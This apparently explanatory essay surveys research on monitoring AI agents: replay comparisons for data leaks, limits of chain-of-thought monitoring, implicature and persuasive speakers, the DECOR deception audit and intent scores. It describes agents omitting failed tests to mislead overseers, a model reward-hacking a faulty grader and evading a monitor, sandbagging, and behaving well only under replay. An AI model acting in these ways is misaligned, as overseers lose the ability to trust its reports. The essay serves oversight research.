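One comparison is enough only if a system always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise, the two runs may differ or agree by chance. In the leak experiment, two other customers had the same value one time in four, so a leak looked like no leak in a quarter of the pairs. With k runs, the probability that all the values match is 4^(1−k), or about 1.6% for four runs. Monitors that compared only the stated value scored 88.4% with two runs (87.5% in theory), 99.3% with four (99.2%) and 99.8% with eight (100.0%).

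Those leaks were easy to detect because the stated value depended completely on the other customer's data. A slight influence takes many more runs to detect. Xu shows that if a change to the input shifts the probability of some output by ε, the number of runs needed under each condition grows in proportion to 1/ε². If the user's opinion moves the chance of a yes from 50% to 60%, a monitor needs on the order of a hundred runs with each opinion to detect the shift. If the chance moves only to 51%, it needs on the order of ten thousand.

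A monitor also has to compare a change in output with how often the output changes anyway. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations in which a user pushes back on a model's answer, and matched each with a copy that left the pushback out. Under some conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 26% of the time with no pushback at all. Without the matched copies, a monitor would have attributed changes like these to the pushback. Even a change that pushback does cause may be harmless. On arithmetic problems, one model responded to pushback by reworking the problem and correcting its mistake, while another dropped correct answers without any written work.

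### Comparing one field or everything

The monitor also has to decide which differences count. Language models rarely phrase things the same way twice, so a rule to block whenever two runs differ would block nearly every clean session. When Xu gave monitors this rule, six of the seven ignored differences in wording and compared the values instead. Qwen-72B applied the rule literally and scored 55% with two runs.

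A monitor that compares only one field raises few false alarms but can miss leaks elsewhere. Xu added a second detail to the responses, mentioned in passing, that could also leak. Monitors that compared only the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but 1.4% of leaks in the passing detail, and they flagged 0.9% of clean sessions. Monitors told to compare everything caught 90.4% of leaks in the passing detail but flagged 75.7% of clean sessions. GPT-4o fell between these extremes, catching 40% of leaks in the passing detail and flagging 6% of clean sessions.

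Xu gives a formula for the trade-off. If a monitor blocks whenever any field it compares has changed, then

balanced accuracy = ½ (1 + Pβ)

where P is the probability that a leak, if there is one, is in a field the monitor compares, and β is the probability that none of those fields changes harmlessly. Each additional field raises P and lowers β. Imagine a response with ten fields, each equally likely to contain the leak and each with a 20% chance of changing harmlessly between runs. Comparing one field scores 54%. Four or five fields bring this to 58%, which is the maximum, and all ten score 55%. If harmless changes occurred only 1% of the time, comparing all ten would score 95%. It therefore pays to compare things that seldom vary by accident, such as the meaning of a statement rather than its wording.

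For the login report, an overseer would compare the versions by whether they mention the failed tests, ignoring the phrasing. An agent could then pass by mentioning the failures in a vague aside that no one would notice, unless the overseer had thought to check for that too.

Comparing the wrong feature can also produce a convincing false alarm. Pandey and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked the hidden reason for a busy slot. They first found a significant effect that held up across repeated tests. When they read the outputs, they saw that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that happened to appear more often in one condition. After correcting this, they found no leaks in 80 episodes.

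### From leaks to intentions

The bound is a theorem, so it doesn't depend on these experiments. The measured scores deserve more caution. *The Oversight Gap* is a single-author preprint, its cases are synthetic, and its strongest monitors, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind those available in late 2026. Adding one sentence to the prompt changed the average score by 25 points, so other wordings might change it again.

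Xu tried to get closer to a real system by exploiting a known flaw in a production server's software. Monitors again scored about 50% with one run and over 90% with two runs and the rule. The exact figures differ between the main text and the appendix (92.6% and 91.1% with two runs and the rule). The main text also describes changing the other customer's data between the two runs, while the appendix describes comparing the faulty software with a repaired version. If nobody had found the flaw yet, an overseer could use only the first method.

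Xu reports that an earlier version of the benchmark had a worse problem. The other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the case. Two leading language models had wrongly certified that none of the 40 domains contained a clue to the right answer. Correcting the problem overturned three of Xu's findings. The current version relies on a proof that the clue is gone, which is much better evidence than the models' certification.

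The biggest difference is between detecting a leak and inferring an intention. If an assistant's answer changes with another customer's data, it has leaked, whatever the reason, but a change in output is only evidence of intent. In the scheduling case, as Pandey and colleagues note, the agent might have offered a different slot because of a harmless tie-break, a deliberate choice or an instruction that someone had planted. The two runs show that the hidden reason affected the offer, but not what its purpose was. Xu likewise treats *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms, as an analogy and did not test it. A system that can recognise replays could also behave well only during them, in which case even a large number of replays would reveal little about its policy.

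### When the transcript includes reasoning

Many transcripts also contain a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. Including it can't reduce the total variation distance, because a monitor can ignore it. It may help a lot, because a candid agent and a concealing agent might write the same login report after quite different reasoning.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out when reasoning can help a monitor. They call the prompt X, the reasoning Z, the output O and the attribute that the monitor is looking for Y. An example of Y is whether a program cheats by hardcoding the answers to its tests. They compare the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with the best that reads only the prompt. The gain in accuracy, δ, satisfies

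0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the *mutual information* between the attribute and the reasoning, which measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the attribute once the prompt is known. If it is zero, the reasoning doesn't help. If it is 0.02 (in natural-log units), the gain is at most 20 percentage points. The limit is informative only when the mutual information is small. On a yes-or-no question, guessing is already right at least half the time, so no monitor can gain more than 50 points, and the formula gives a lower limit than that only when the mutual information is below 0.125.

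It might seem enough for the reasoning to be closely connected to the output. Anwar and colleagues show that some connection is necessary but that it isn't sufficient, because

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side measures everything the reasoning reveals about the output, but only the first term on the right concerns the attribute. Suppose an agent decides in its reasoning whether its report will use bullet points or paragraphs, but doesn't consider which test results to include. The reasoning then helps a monitor predict the report, but not whether the agent will omit the failures.

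A real monitor can also perform worse than the best possible one. It may misjudge what output the reasoning will lead to, which Anwar and colleagues call an *information gap*. Or it may know the output but fail to recognise the attribute in it, which they call *elicitation error*. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models. Xu's monitors seem to have failed in a similar way when they missed a blood type in an address field until someone told them to check. The information gap matters more if an agent writes its reasoning in a private code, in which case the best monitor may be another copy of the agent.

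Their experiments show that the connection between reasoning and output can weaken during training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on hard mathematics problems with a faulty grader that accepted any negative number as correct. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine, including correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that exploited the fault. A monitor reading the reasoning became much less accurate, although the training had not rewarded the model for fooling a monitor. When they added a reward for passing the monitor, its accuracy fell further.

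They then rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning informative about its output. Their contrastive estimate of this compares the probability of an output after its own reasoning with its average probability across the reasoning from 16 runs on the same prompt. Reasoning that fits all the outputs equally well earns no reward. With this reward, the model never learned to exploit the grader on the mathematics problems, and the monitor stayed accurate. When translating theorems into a formal language, the model exploited the grader less often but didn't stop.

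The mathematics assumes that the attribute depends only on the prompt and the output. This is true of hardcoded test answers, which are visible in the code, but not of intent, which the login report did not settle. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis covers properties of the model itself, such as whether it knows that it is in a test. For intent, even the necessary condition can fail. An agent might leave out the failures every time, regardless of its reasoning. The reasoning would then not help predict what the report will say, yet it could still contain the reason for the omission.

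## How do listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker did not say?

In ordinary conversation, listeners use assumptions about what the speaker knows and wants to infer more than a remark literally states. An overseer who can't run an agent again can still do the same.

Paul Grice gave the classic account in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He started from the idea that conversation is normally cooperative. Listeners expect a speaker to tell the truth, stay relevant and give as much information as the exchange requires. If a remark seems to fall short, they look for an explanation in which the speaker is still cooperating. Grice called the conclusion they reach an *implicature*, something a speaker conveys without literally saying it.

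### From "some" to "not all"

Suppose an agent reports, "Some of the tests failed." Most readers would conclude that some of them passed. The sentence doesn't say so, and it would still be true if every test had failed. On Grice's account, the reader gets to "not all" roughly like this:

1. The agent could have written "All of the tests failed", which is just as short and more informative.
2. A cooperative agent that believed this would have written it, because the reader obviously wants to know.
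3. So the agent doesn't believe that all the tests failed.
4. The agent has seen every result, so it would believe this if it were true.
5. So some of the tests passed.

Linguists call the inference from "some" to "not all" a *scalar implicature*, because "some" and "all" lie on a scale from weaker to stronger. A speaker can cancel the inference. "Some of the tests failed. In fact, all of them did" is odd but not contradictory. An agent whose tests all failed can therefore write "some" without stating a falsehood.

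Without the fourth step, the reader can conclude only that the agent doesn't know that all the tests failed, which would also be true if it had run only half of them. The same step matters when a referee writes only that "James has very good handwriting". *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) discusses a model of such faint praise by Harris, Corner and Hahn. Leaving out better qualities suggests that James has none if the referee would know of them, but not if the referee has only ever seen his letters.

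Listeners may also compare a remark with a plainer one the speaker could have made. *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* (Fang and Li, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged how much a claim needed checking. In most scenarios, they trusted "Jack owns two cars" more than "I am certain Jack owns two cars". One explanation is that the plain sentence would normally have been enough, so a listener wonders why the speaker mentioned certainty.

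### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice's account doesn't specify how strongly a reader should believe "not all". Goodman, Frank and other cognitive scientists developed the Rational Speech Act model, which expresses his reasoning as probabilities. The model has three parts.

The *literal listener*, L₀, takes a sentence at face value. This listener rules out the states of the world in which the sentence is false and leaves the others in their original proportions:

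L₀(state | sentence) ∝ P(state) if the sentence is true in that state, and 0 if it is false

The *speaker*, S, knows the true state and prefers sentences that would lead the literal listener to believe in it:

S(sentence | state) ∝ exp(α × ln L₀(state | sentence))

The parameter α sets how reliably the speaker picks the most informative sentence. When α is very large, the speaker almost always picks it. When α is 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and the speaker chooses each sentence in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would assign to the truth after hearing it.

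The *pragmatic listener*, L₁, applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice:

L₁(state | sentence) ∝ S(sentence | state) × P(state)

In principle, the speaker could then reason about this listener, who could reason about that speaker, and so on forever, but starting from a literal listener stops the regress.

Suppose the reader of the test report already knows that at least one test failed and thinks it equally likely that all failed or only some did. The agent can write "some failed" or "all failed". "All failed" would make the literal listener certain that all the tests failed. "Some failed" is true either way, so the literal listener would still give each possibility a probability of 1/2.

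If all the tests failed, the speaker therefore gives "all failed" a weight of 1 and "some failed" a weight of 1/2. The weights become 2/3 and 1/3 when rescaled to add up to 1. If only some of the tests failed, "all failed" is false, so the speaker always writes "some failed".

| What happened | Chance of writing "some failed" | Chance of writing "all failed" |
|---|---|---|
| All the tests failed | 1/3 | 2/3 |
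| Only some of them failed | 1 | 0 |

On reading "some failed", the pragmatic listener calculates

P(not all failed | "some failed") = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 3/4

Belief in "not all" rises from the literal 1/2 to 3/4. The literal reading would be correct only if the agent were equally likely to write "some failed" whether or not all failed, a condition called coarsening at random. Here the probability of writing it is 1/3 if all failed and 1 if not all did.

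A more reliable speaker makes the inference stronger. With α at 4, the agent would write "some failed" only one time in 17 when all the tests had failed, and the listener's belief in "not all" would be 94%. Part of the inference doesn't depend on the speaker being helpful. An agent that picked at random between the true sentences would still bring the listener's belief to 2/3, because it would always write "some failed" when only some tests had failed, but only half the time when all of them had.

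The inference from "some failed" to "not all failed" is weaker when the agent may not know whether all the tests failed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent checked only a few tests and knows only that some failed. It would then have to write "some failed" whether or not they all did. This possibility raises the overall chance that the agent writes "some failed" when all the tests failed from 1/3 to 2/3, and the listener's belief in "not all" drops to 60%. All these figures also depend on the list of alternatives, which here has only two sentences.

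### A speaker who wants to persuade

An agent that wants the overseer to accept its work may not be cooperative in Grice's sense. Barnett and colleagues extend the model to speakers who want the listener to believe something in particular, true or not. Their speaker's utility has two terms:

utility = ln L₀(true state | sentence) + β × ln L₀(desired state | sentence)

The speaker's utility has two terms. The first is the cooperative speaker's goal of leading the listener to the truth. The second, weighted by β, is higher for sentences that make the literal listener believe in the speaker's desired state. Setting β to 0 gives back the cooperative speaker. The speaker chooses each sentence with probability proportional to exp(α × utility). The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule as before, but assumes the sentence came from this speaker.

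In the test example, with α at 1, the same sentence leads to three different conclusions.

| What the agent wants the reader to believe | Chance of writing "some failed" if all failed | Reader's belief that not all failed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the truth (β = 0) | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| That all the tests failed (β = 1) | 1/5 | 5/6 |
| That some of the tests passed (any β above 0) | 1 | 1/2 |

An agent that wants the failures to look bad would write "all failed" if that were true, so its "some failed" is stronger evidence that some tests passed. An agent that wants them to look minor never writes "all failed", because a literal listener would then rule out what the agent wants it to believe. Its "some failed" is therefore no evidence that any tests passed.

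The last row is a problem for contrastive reading. A literal reader of that agent's report correctly stays at 1/2, but a reader who assumes cooperation goes up to 3/4, so the agent has misled that reader with a true sentence.

Barnett and colleagues also sketch a listener who doesn't know the speaker's bias and infers it along with the facts, which is closer to the overseer's position. Suppose that 5% of agents want to make failures look minor, the rest are cooperative with α = 1, and the overseer later finds out that every test failed. A biased agent would certainly write "some failed", while a cooperative one would have a 1/3 chance of doing so. The probability that this agent is biased therefore rises from 5% to about 14%. If cooperative agents were more careful, with α = 4, it would rise to about 47%. If only some of the tests had failed, both kinds of agent would have written "some failed",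 and the overseer would have learned nothing about bias.

### Why weak evidence can backfire

The model explains how an argument for a conclusion can make a listener less likely to believe that conclusion. Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence. By itself, the testimony is weak evidence of guilt. But a juror may think that a prosecutor with fingerprints or a confession would have presented them, and so become less confident of guilt than before the testimony.

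Suppose a prosecutor offers a juror only weak testimony that the defendant is guilty. If the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor probably has strong evidence and uses it, so weak testimony alone is unlikely. If the defendant is innocent, strong evidence is less likely to exist, and weak testimony may be the best available. The juror should therefore consider the weak testimony more likely if the defendant is innocent, which by Bayes' rule makes it evidence against guilt.

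An overseer who hadn't asked specifically about the login tests can reason the same way about "The login tests pass". An agent that wanted approval and had the full results would probably have written "All the tests pass" if it could.

### The Stick Contest

In a real trial, it is hard to say how strong a piece of evidence is, or what a juror believed beforehand. Barnett and colleagues designed a game that avoids both problems. Two contestants see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, that are hidden from a judge. One contestant wins money if the judge decides that the average length is more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is less. Each contestant shows the judge one stick. The judge knows what each contestant stands to gain.

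The contestants can't invent sticks, so every stick they show is equally truthful, and the first term of the utility drops out, leaving only β to matter. If β is 0, the contestant shows a stick at random. As β grows, the contestant arguing for "longer" becomes more likely to show the longest stick. We can calculate the two extremes if the sticks come in whole inches and all nine lengths are equally likely. Before seeing a stick, the judge should assign a 47% probability to an average above five inches, 47% to one below and 7% to exactly five (figures are rounded).

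| Stick shown by the "longer" contestant | Probability of an average above five inches, if the stick was chosen at random | The same, if it is the longest of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 54% | 3% |
| 7 inches | 61% | 20% |
| 8 inches | 68% | 46% |
| 9 inches | 74% | 69% |

A six-inch stick chosen at random is weak evidence that the five sticks average more than five inches. If it is the longest of the five, the others are six inches at most, and the average can exceed five only if nearly all of them are close to six. Even an eight-inch stick leaves the judge no more confident than before. The simulations by Barnett and colleagues show the same pattern, and the effect spreads to longer sticks as β increases.

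Of the 804 people recruited online for the experiment, 723 finished and passed the attention checks. Participants first saw sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which one each contestant would show. They then acted as judge, saw one stick from a different hidden set, and answered on a slider that ran from 0 (definitely shorter) to 100 (definitely longer). The first stick was one to four inches from the midpoint, in the direction that favoured the contestant showing it.

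In the first phase, 485 participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When people in this group saw a weak stick, only one inch beyond the midpoint, it counted against the contestant: their average judgement was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant. The other 238 expected contestants to show something weaker, and those who saw a weak stick averaged 50.1. One participant explained the negative inference in almost Gricean terms: "the blue would have shown a longer one if it was there".

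An earlier sample of 708 people gave a similar result. Those who expected the strongest evidence averaged 37.5 after a six-inch stick, and the rest showed no weak evidence effect. The drop was modest in both samples. Someone who was certain that a six-inch stick was the longest should have ended up near zero, so most participants seem to have assumed that speakers usually, but not always, show the longest stick.

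The experiment didn't assign people their expectations, so the two groups may have differed in some other way. The groups did about equally well on further checks of whether their answers were consistent, and leaving out those who failed made almost no difference, which makes inattention a less likely explanation. The order of the tasks is harder to dismiss, because everyone played contestant before judge, which may have prompted them to think about the contestant's strategy. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aren't claiming that people reason this way spontaneously. An overseer who reads a report without first being asked what a self-serving agent would write might not reason this way.

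### Comparing the model with its rivals

A listener could show the weak evidence effect without thinking about the speaker at all. In *anchor-and-adjust* models, people compare each piece of evidence with a reference point and adjust their belief up or down:

new belief = old belief + η × (strength of evidence − R)

Here η is the size of the adjustment and R is the reference point. If R is 0, favourable evidence can never lower belief. McKenzie, Lee and Chen proposed instead that R is above 0 because evidence has to reach a "minimum acceptable strength". Favourable evidence weaker than that counts as unfavourable.

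Barnett and colleagues fitted both kinds of model, and several versions of their own model, to the judgements. They compared the models using WAIC, a score that is lower (better) when a model predicts well and higher when it is more flexible.

| Model | WAIC (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Anchor-and-adjust with R = 0 | 57.7 ± 9.9 |
| Minimum acceptable strength | −13.3 ± 9.6 |
| Pragmatic listener, the same for everyone | −13.3 ± 9.5 |
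| Mix of pragmatic and literal listeners, depending on what participants expected of contestants | −16.4 ± 9.1 |

The last model performed best, with an estimated β of 2.26. It modeled people who expected the strongest evidence as almost entirely pragmatic listeners and those who expected weaker evidence as mostly literal ones, with weights on the pragmatic listener of 0.99 and 0.1, respectively.

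This is weaker support than it appears from the ranking. The winning model leads by about 3 points, much less than either model's standard error. The standard error of the difference could be smaller, since both models predict the same answers, but the comparison doesn't include it. The winning model also had the advantage of using each participant's answers from the first phase. Without that information, the pragmatic model and minimum acceptable strength tied at −13.3. Barnett and colleagues didn't fit a version of minimum acceptable strength in which R depends on what the participant expects of the contestant, although they note that this is possible. Their model also had to lower every predicted answer by about 11 points, which they attribute to a general bias in how people used the slider.

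The better evidence for the pragmatic account is the 15-point gap between the two groups. Under a model that leaves out the speaker, there is no reason to expect people's guesses about contestants to predict how they judge a stick. Such a model could fit the gap by letting R vary with expectations, but it would then include the speaker too.

Some of the 238 participants may have reasoned a step further. When asked about their strategy as contestants, one wrote, "show some variation to gain trust". A contestant who always shows the longest stick looks biased, so one who wants to avoid that impression might hold it back. Barnett and colleagues added a listener who allows for this, and the WAIC improved slightly, to −18.3, while a second measure of fit stayed the same. An agent that expects scrutiny could likewise admit to a small failure to seem candid, so what a reader should conclude from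 the admission depends on how far each side anticipates the other.

### Neglecting other causes

Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman had offered a different explanation in *When good evidence goes bad* (2011), one that doesn't involve the speaker. In their first experiment, participants judged how likely public policies were to succeed. One question, which Fang and Li reproduce, was whether Afghanistan, then fighting a Taliban insurgency, would have a stable government in five years. Some participants also read that the European Union had pledged 9,000 troops to protect population centres. They thought a stable government less likely than those who hadn't read this, even though people asked separately said the troops would make it more likely.

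Fernbach and colleagues argue that people concentrate on the cause they are given and neglect the others. "People take what you suggest and run with it," Fernbach said in Brown University's announcement (2011). People asked only whether Afghanistan will be stable think of their own reasons why it might be, but those told about the troops consider just whether 9,000 soldiers could stabilize the country, and decide that they probably couldn't.

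Two of their five experiments used bets. Participants could take $10 for certain, or $30 if a predicted outcome occurred. The bet pays more on average if the outcome's probability is above one third. The outcomes included the Republicans winning back the House of Representatives in 2010 and the milk in a fridge spoiling by a certain date. People who read weak supporting evidence, such as a 30-minute power cut to the fridge, were less willing to bet on the outcome.

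Fernbach and colleagues tested the rival pragmatic explanation, that weak evidence implies the absence of stronger evidence. They write in their abstract, reproduced in the forum post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* (2011), that their second experiment "ruled out a pragmatic explanation". Several readers of the post were unconvinced, arguing that people usually offer their best evidence for a claim, so lowering one's estimate after a weak argument is often reasonable. Another replied that this habit would be harmful with something like a scientific study, whose weak support for a conclusion isn't an advocate's best argument.

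Barnett and colleagues reply in general terms and don't discuss the second experiment. They accept that accounts with and without a speaker can both explain the basic effect, and say that the two mechanisms needn't conflict. They therefore argue that researchers should ask when the effect occurs, since only the pragmatic account implies that it depends on what the listener expects of the speaker.

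This seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't address Fernbach and colleagues' second experiment. If that experiment worked, people can show the effect even when they aren't inferring that stronger evidence is missing. The Stick Contest can't refute this, because it used a different task with a known persuader. Neglect of other causes explains the milk case well, since milk can spoil for many reasons that a participant might forget, but it is unclear what a judge in the Stick Contest would be forgetting. Most likely, two different processes can produce the same drop in belief.

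A true and apparently favourable statement may also count against the speaker because of its content alone. In *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, Bhui and Gershman studied the car rental company Avis's slogan, "We're No. 2—that means we try harder". When they changed what participants believed about the economic environment, the slogan's effectiveness changed as their Bayesian model predicted. A customer who thinks that the best company usually becomes the largest may take second place as bad news, whatever else Avis could have said.

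An overseer may distrust an agent after it gives a weakly favourable report. This is reasonable if the overseer is inferring that the agent had nothing better to report, provided that the agent knew the results and wanted approval. It is a mistake if the report has merely drawn the overseer's attention away from other reasons to think the work is good. One way to tell these cases apart would be to have a program pick one test result at random and show it to the overseer, who knows how it was picked. A single pass would then be weak evidence that the code works. If the overseer still became less confident, the reason could not be anything the agent had left out.

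## Do language-model monitors notice true statements that mislead?

Agents produce far more reports than people can read, so the monitor is often another language model. This model has to detect when a true statement is misleading, such as when an agent writes "The login tests pass" to hide other failures. Most tests of deception in language models check for false statements instead.

In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an output can deceive. *Fabrication* is producing false content, such as an invented citation. *Omission* is leaving out relevant true information. *Pragmatic distortion* is making technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implicature. The team then looked at which of the three appear in 50 existing benchmarks, the standard sets of test cases researchers use to compare models.

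| Mechanism | Example from a test report | Does a literal check catch it? | Benchmarks that test it, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "All the tests pass", when four failed | Yes, with access to the log | 50 |
| Omission | "The login tests pass", when four others failed | No, unless the instructions required a full list | 9 |
| Pragmatic distortion | "Some of the tests failed", when all of them did | No | 3 |

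The last two overlap. The bare login report omits the failures, and because readers expect to hear about failures, it also implies there were none.

Benchmarks cover omission and distortion less than fabrication because they are harder to test for. A benchmark designer needs only the right answer to test for fabrication, but has to specify what the model should have mentioned to test for omission, and what a reader would infer to test for distortion. Three benchmarks touch on distortion, though none makes it the main focus. One tests misdirection in a social deduction game, another tests flattery that affirms a user's framing without stating anything false, and the third tests unethical persuasion. Shi and colleagues warn that a system that deceives strategically may prefer distortion because it is the hardest kind of deception to detect.

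Some detectors exclude true but misleading statements on purpose. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, explicitly limits its target to statements that the model believes to be false. It uses probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Even a perfect detector of this kind would not flag the login report.

Shi and colleagues count an output as deceptive if it systematically produces or maintains false beliefs, whether it is a side effect of training or the system chose it because misleading someone served an objective. Under this definition, a monitor can check whether a report will mislead its reader without first determining whether the agent meant it to.

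### How DECOR audits a response

Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, take this approach. Their monitor draws on Information Manipulation Theory, which the communication researcher Steven McCornack proposed in 1992. According to the theory, people seldom deceive by inventing things outright. They mostly alter information that is otherwise true. DECOR works in three steps:

1. One language model splits the context, meaning everything the prompt told the system about its situation, into single facts. It gives each fact a weight from 1 to 3 (the conclusion depends on it).
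2. A second model checks how the response treats each fact and gives it four scores, each 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1. *Quantity* covers omission and one-sided emphasis, *quality* covers falsehood, *relation* covers changing the subject, and *manner* covers vagueness and euphemism.
3. The program averages the four scores for each fact, then takes the weighted average over all the facts:

deception index = sum of (weight × average score) / sum of weights

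In one example, a system has to promote a new college that has no elite partnerships. Its response omits this fact and says the college is "actively expanding" such partnerships. DECOR gives the omitted fact the maximum score for quantity.

A single omission has a small effect on the index. Suppose the context of the login report contains four facts: the agent edited some files (weight 1), the overseer asked for a repair to the login page (2), the login tests pass (3) and four other tests fail (3). If the report's only fault is omitting the failures, the fact about them scores 1 for quantity and 0 on the other three dimensions, an average of 0.25. The index is then 3 × 0.25 / 9, or about 0.08. A report that mentioned everything but was slightly vague throughout would get the same score. Cai and colleagues found that averaging the four scores generally worked better than taking the highest,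 which they attribute to models spreading their manipulation over several dimensions. The login report misleads on only one dimension, quantity.

DECOR compares a response with the available facts, not with other responses the system could have given. It accounts for alternatives only indirectly, through its list of facts, which is also a list of things the response might have mentioned. An omission counts against the response only if a reasonable reader would have needed the missing information. But DECOR doesn't estimate how often a candid system would leave out the same fact, so its index can't serve as a likelihood in Bayes' rule.

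### What DECOR's results show

The main test used 600 prompts from the DeceptionBench benchmark that give the system some reason to deceive, such as a bonus for a sale. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its thoughts and a response to each prompt, and two expert annotators judged 47% of the responses deceptive. Cai and colleagues measured the monitors' accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a random deceptive response a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

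They compared DECOR with directly asking a model whether the response was deceptive, with and without examples, and with three more elaborate monitors. These were DeceptionBench's judge, which works from definitions of deceptive intent and behaviour; CoT Red-Handed, originally a monitor for sabotage in code; and Constitutional Monitor, whose developers had refined its prompt on synthetic data. GPT-4o was the judge in every case.

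| Monitor | AUROC on responses | AUROC on written thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0.899 | 0.854 |
| Asking directly, with two examples | 0.895 | 0.870 |
| DeceptionBench's judge | 0.906 | 0.875 |
| Constitutional Monitor | 0.924 | 0.810 |
| CoT Red-Handed | 0.931 | 0.852 |
| DECOR | 0.935 | 0.920 |

DECOR has a clear lead on the thoughts but barely beats CoT Red-Handed on the responses. With Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4o, its score on responses rose to 0.974. But the other monitors ran only on GPT-4o, so asking a newer model directly might have done just as well. On a second benchmark, with 47 conversations of several turns, DECOR scored 0.654 and the next-best monitor 0.597, each with a standard deviation of 0.064, so the difference is too small to conclude much.

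Removing parts of DECOR is more informative. Without the weights, its score on responses fell from 0.935 to 0.910. When the model also applied the four dimensions to the whole context at once, instead of to one fact at a time, the score fell to 0.891, slightly below the score for asking directly. The theory's four dimensions apparently did not help by themselves. The gain came from making the monitor go through the facts one by one. Similarly, Xu's monitors missed evidence they had been given until someone told them what to compare.

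None of these figures measures how well monitors notice true statements that mislead, because the annotators' label covered invented facts as well as concealment and vagueness, and there is no separate score for responses that contained nothing false. Quality violations were the least common of the four kinds, yet removing the quality dimension generally reduced accuracy the most. Falsehood is therefore a useful clue on this benchmark, but a monitor reading the login report wouldn't have it.

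The prompts also make the motive unusually plain. In one, a marketing manager tells a copywriter that he wants to create the illusion of a steep discount, and DECOR lists this aim among the facts and gives it the highest weight. Overseers rarely get a written statement of what an agent is trying to hide. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how well DECOR detects subtler deception in ordinary conversation.

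In one of the cases DECOR missed, a salesperson on commission is talking to a customer with sensitive skin. The response admits that product A "isn't specifically formulated for sensitivity like Product B" and offers to compare the two, but still steers the customer towards A. DECOR gave every fact a score of 0 because the response had disclosed the important fact. The problem was the recommendation, which a comparison with the facts doesn't assess. Detecting the problem requires considering why a salesperson would recommend A to this customer rather than B.

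### Inferring intent from related questions

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) try to infer a model's intent by comparing its answers to related questions. They study false answers rather than true but misleading ones, but their work shows how easily such comparisons can lead to wrong inferences about intent.

Models received a shuffled list of facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" and were asked whether the first person in a chain could reach the last. The answer was yes unless one link was missing. The chains had 3 to 80 people, with 1,000 questions for each combination of question type and chain length. After a question about a broken chain, the model got a follow-up in the same conversation about a stretch half as long with the same link missing.

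Wu and colleagues calculate two scores from the answers. The *deceptive intention score* measures whether errors lean one way:

ρ = ½ ln [ P(yes | complete) / P(no | broken) × P(no | complete, reversed) / P(yes | broken, reversed) ]

Each of the four probabilities is the probability of a correct answer. The reversed questions ask whether the first person *cannot* reach the last, so including them cancels out any general habit of saying yes. A model that is equally accurate on complete and broken chains scores 0. A positive score means the model tends to treat chains as complete, which Wu and colleagues call fabrication, and a negative score means it tends to treat them as broken, which they call concealment.

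The *deceptive behaviour score* measures inconsistency:

δ = √(δ₁ × δ₂)

δ₁ is the probability that the model incorrectly answers the long question about a broken chain but correctly answers the short follow-up, and δ₂ is the same probability for the reversed questions. The short question is supposed to reveal what the model believes, and the long one is supposed to reveal what it chooses to say.

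Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone proves deception. A model with a consistent false belief could have a high ρ, and one that guesses when questions get hard could have a high δ. But they argue that high scores on both are strong evidence of deception, because a false belief would also make the follow-up answer wrong, and random guesses wouldn't consistently favor one direction.

The tests covered 16 models, none newer than mid-2025. For most models, both scores rose as the chain got longer, and the two scores were strongly correlated across models (above 0.69). With ten people in the chain, δ was 0.28 for GPT-4o, 0.62 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0 for o4-mini. Larger models tended to score lower, but not reliably.

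However, a careless model with no intent to deceive could also score high on both. Suppose a model sometimes checks every link and otherwise assumes that the chain is complete, as a hurried person might when nearly every link is there. If it checks half of the 40-person questions and 90% of the 20-person ones, it gets all the complete chains right but only half of the broken 40-person chains. Its ρ is then ln 2, or 0.69, and its δ is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. For 20-person chains, if it always checks the 10-person follow-ups, the scores are only 0.11 and 0.10. Both scores therefore rise together as the questions get harder, which is the pattern Wu and colleagues take as a sign of deception. Reversing the questions doesn't rule out carelessness, because the model would still assume that the chain is complete, whether that makes the answer "yes" or "no".

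Several of Wu and colleagues' own findings fit this explanation better. Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote an average of about 29,300 characters of reasoning on broken 40-person chains, but about 6,500 when its answer conflicted with the follow-up. In one example, it listed a missing link as "given" and answered wrongly, then wrote six times as many characters on the easier follow-up and got it right. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may be looking for a shortcut. They also cite psychological research suggesting that lying takes more effort than telling the truth, but here the model reasoned less when it gave the false answer.

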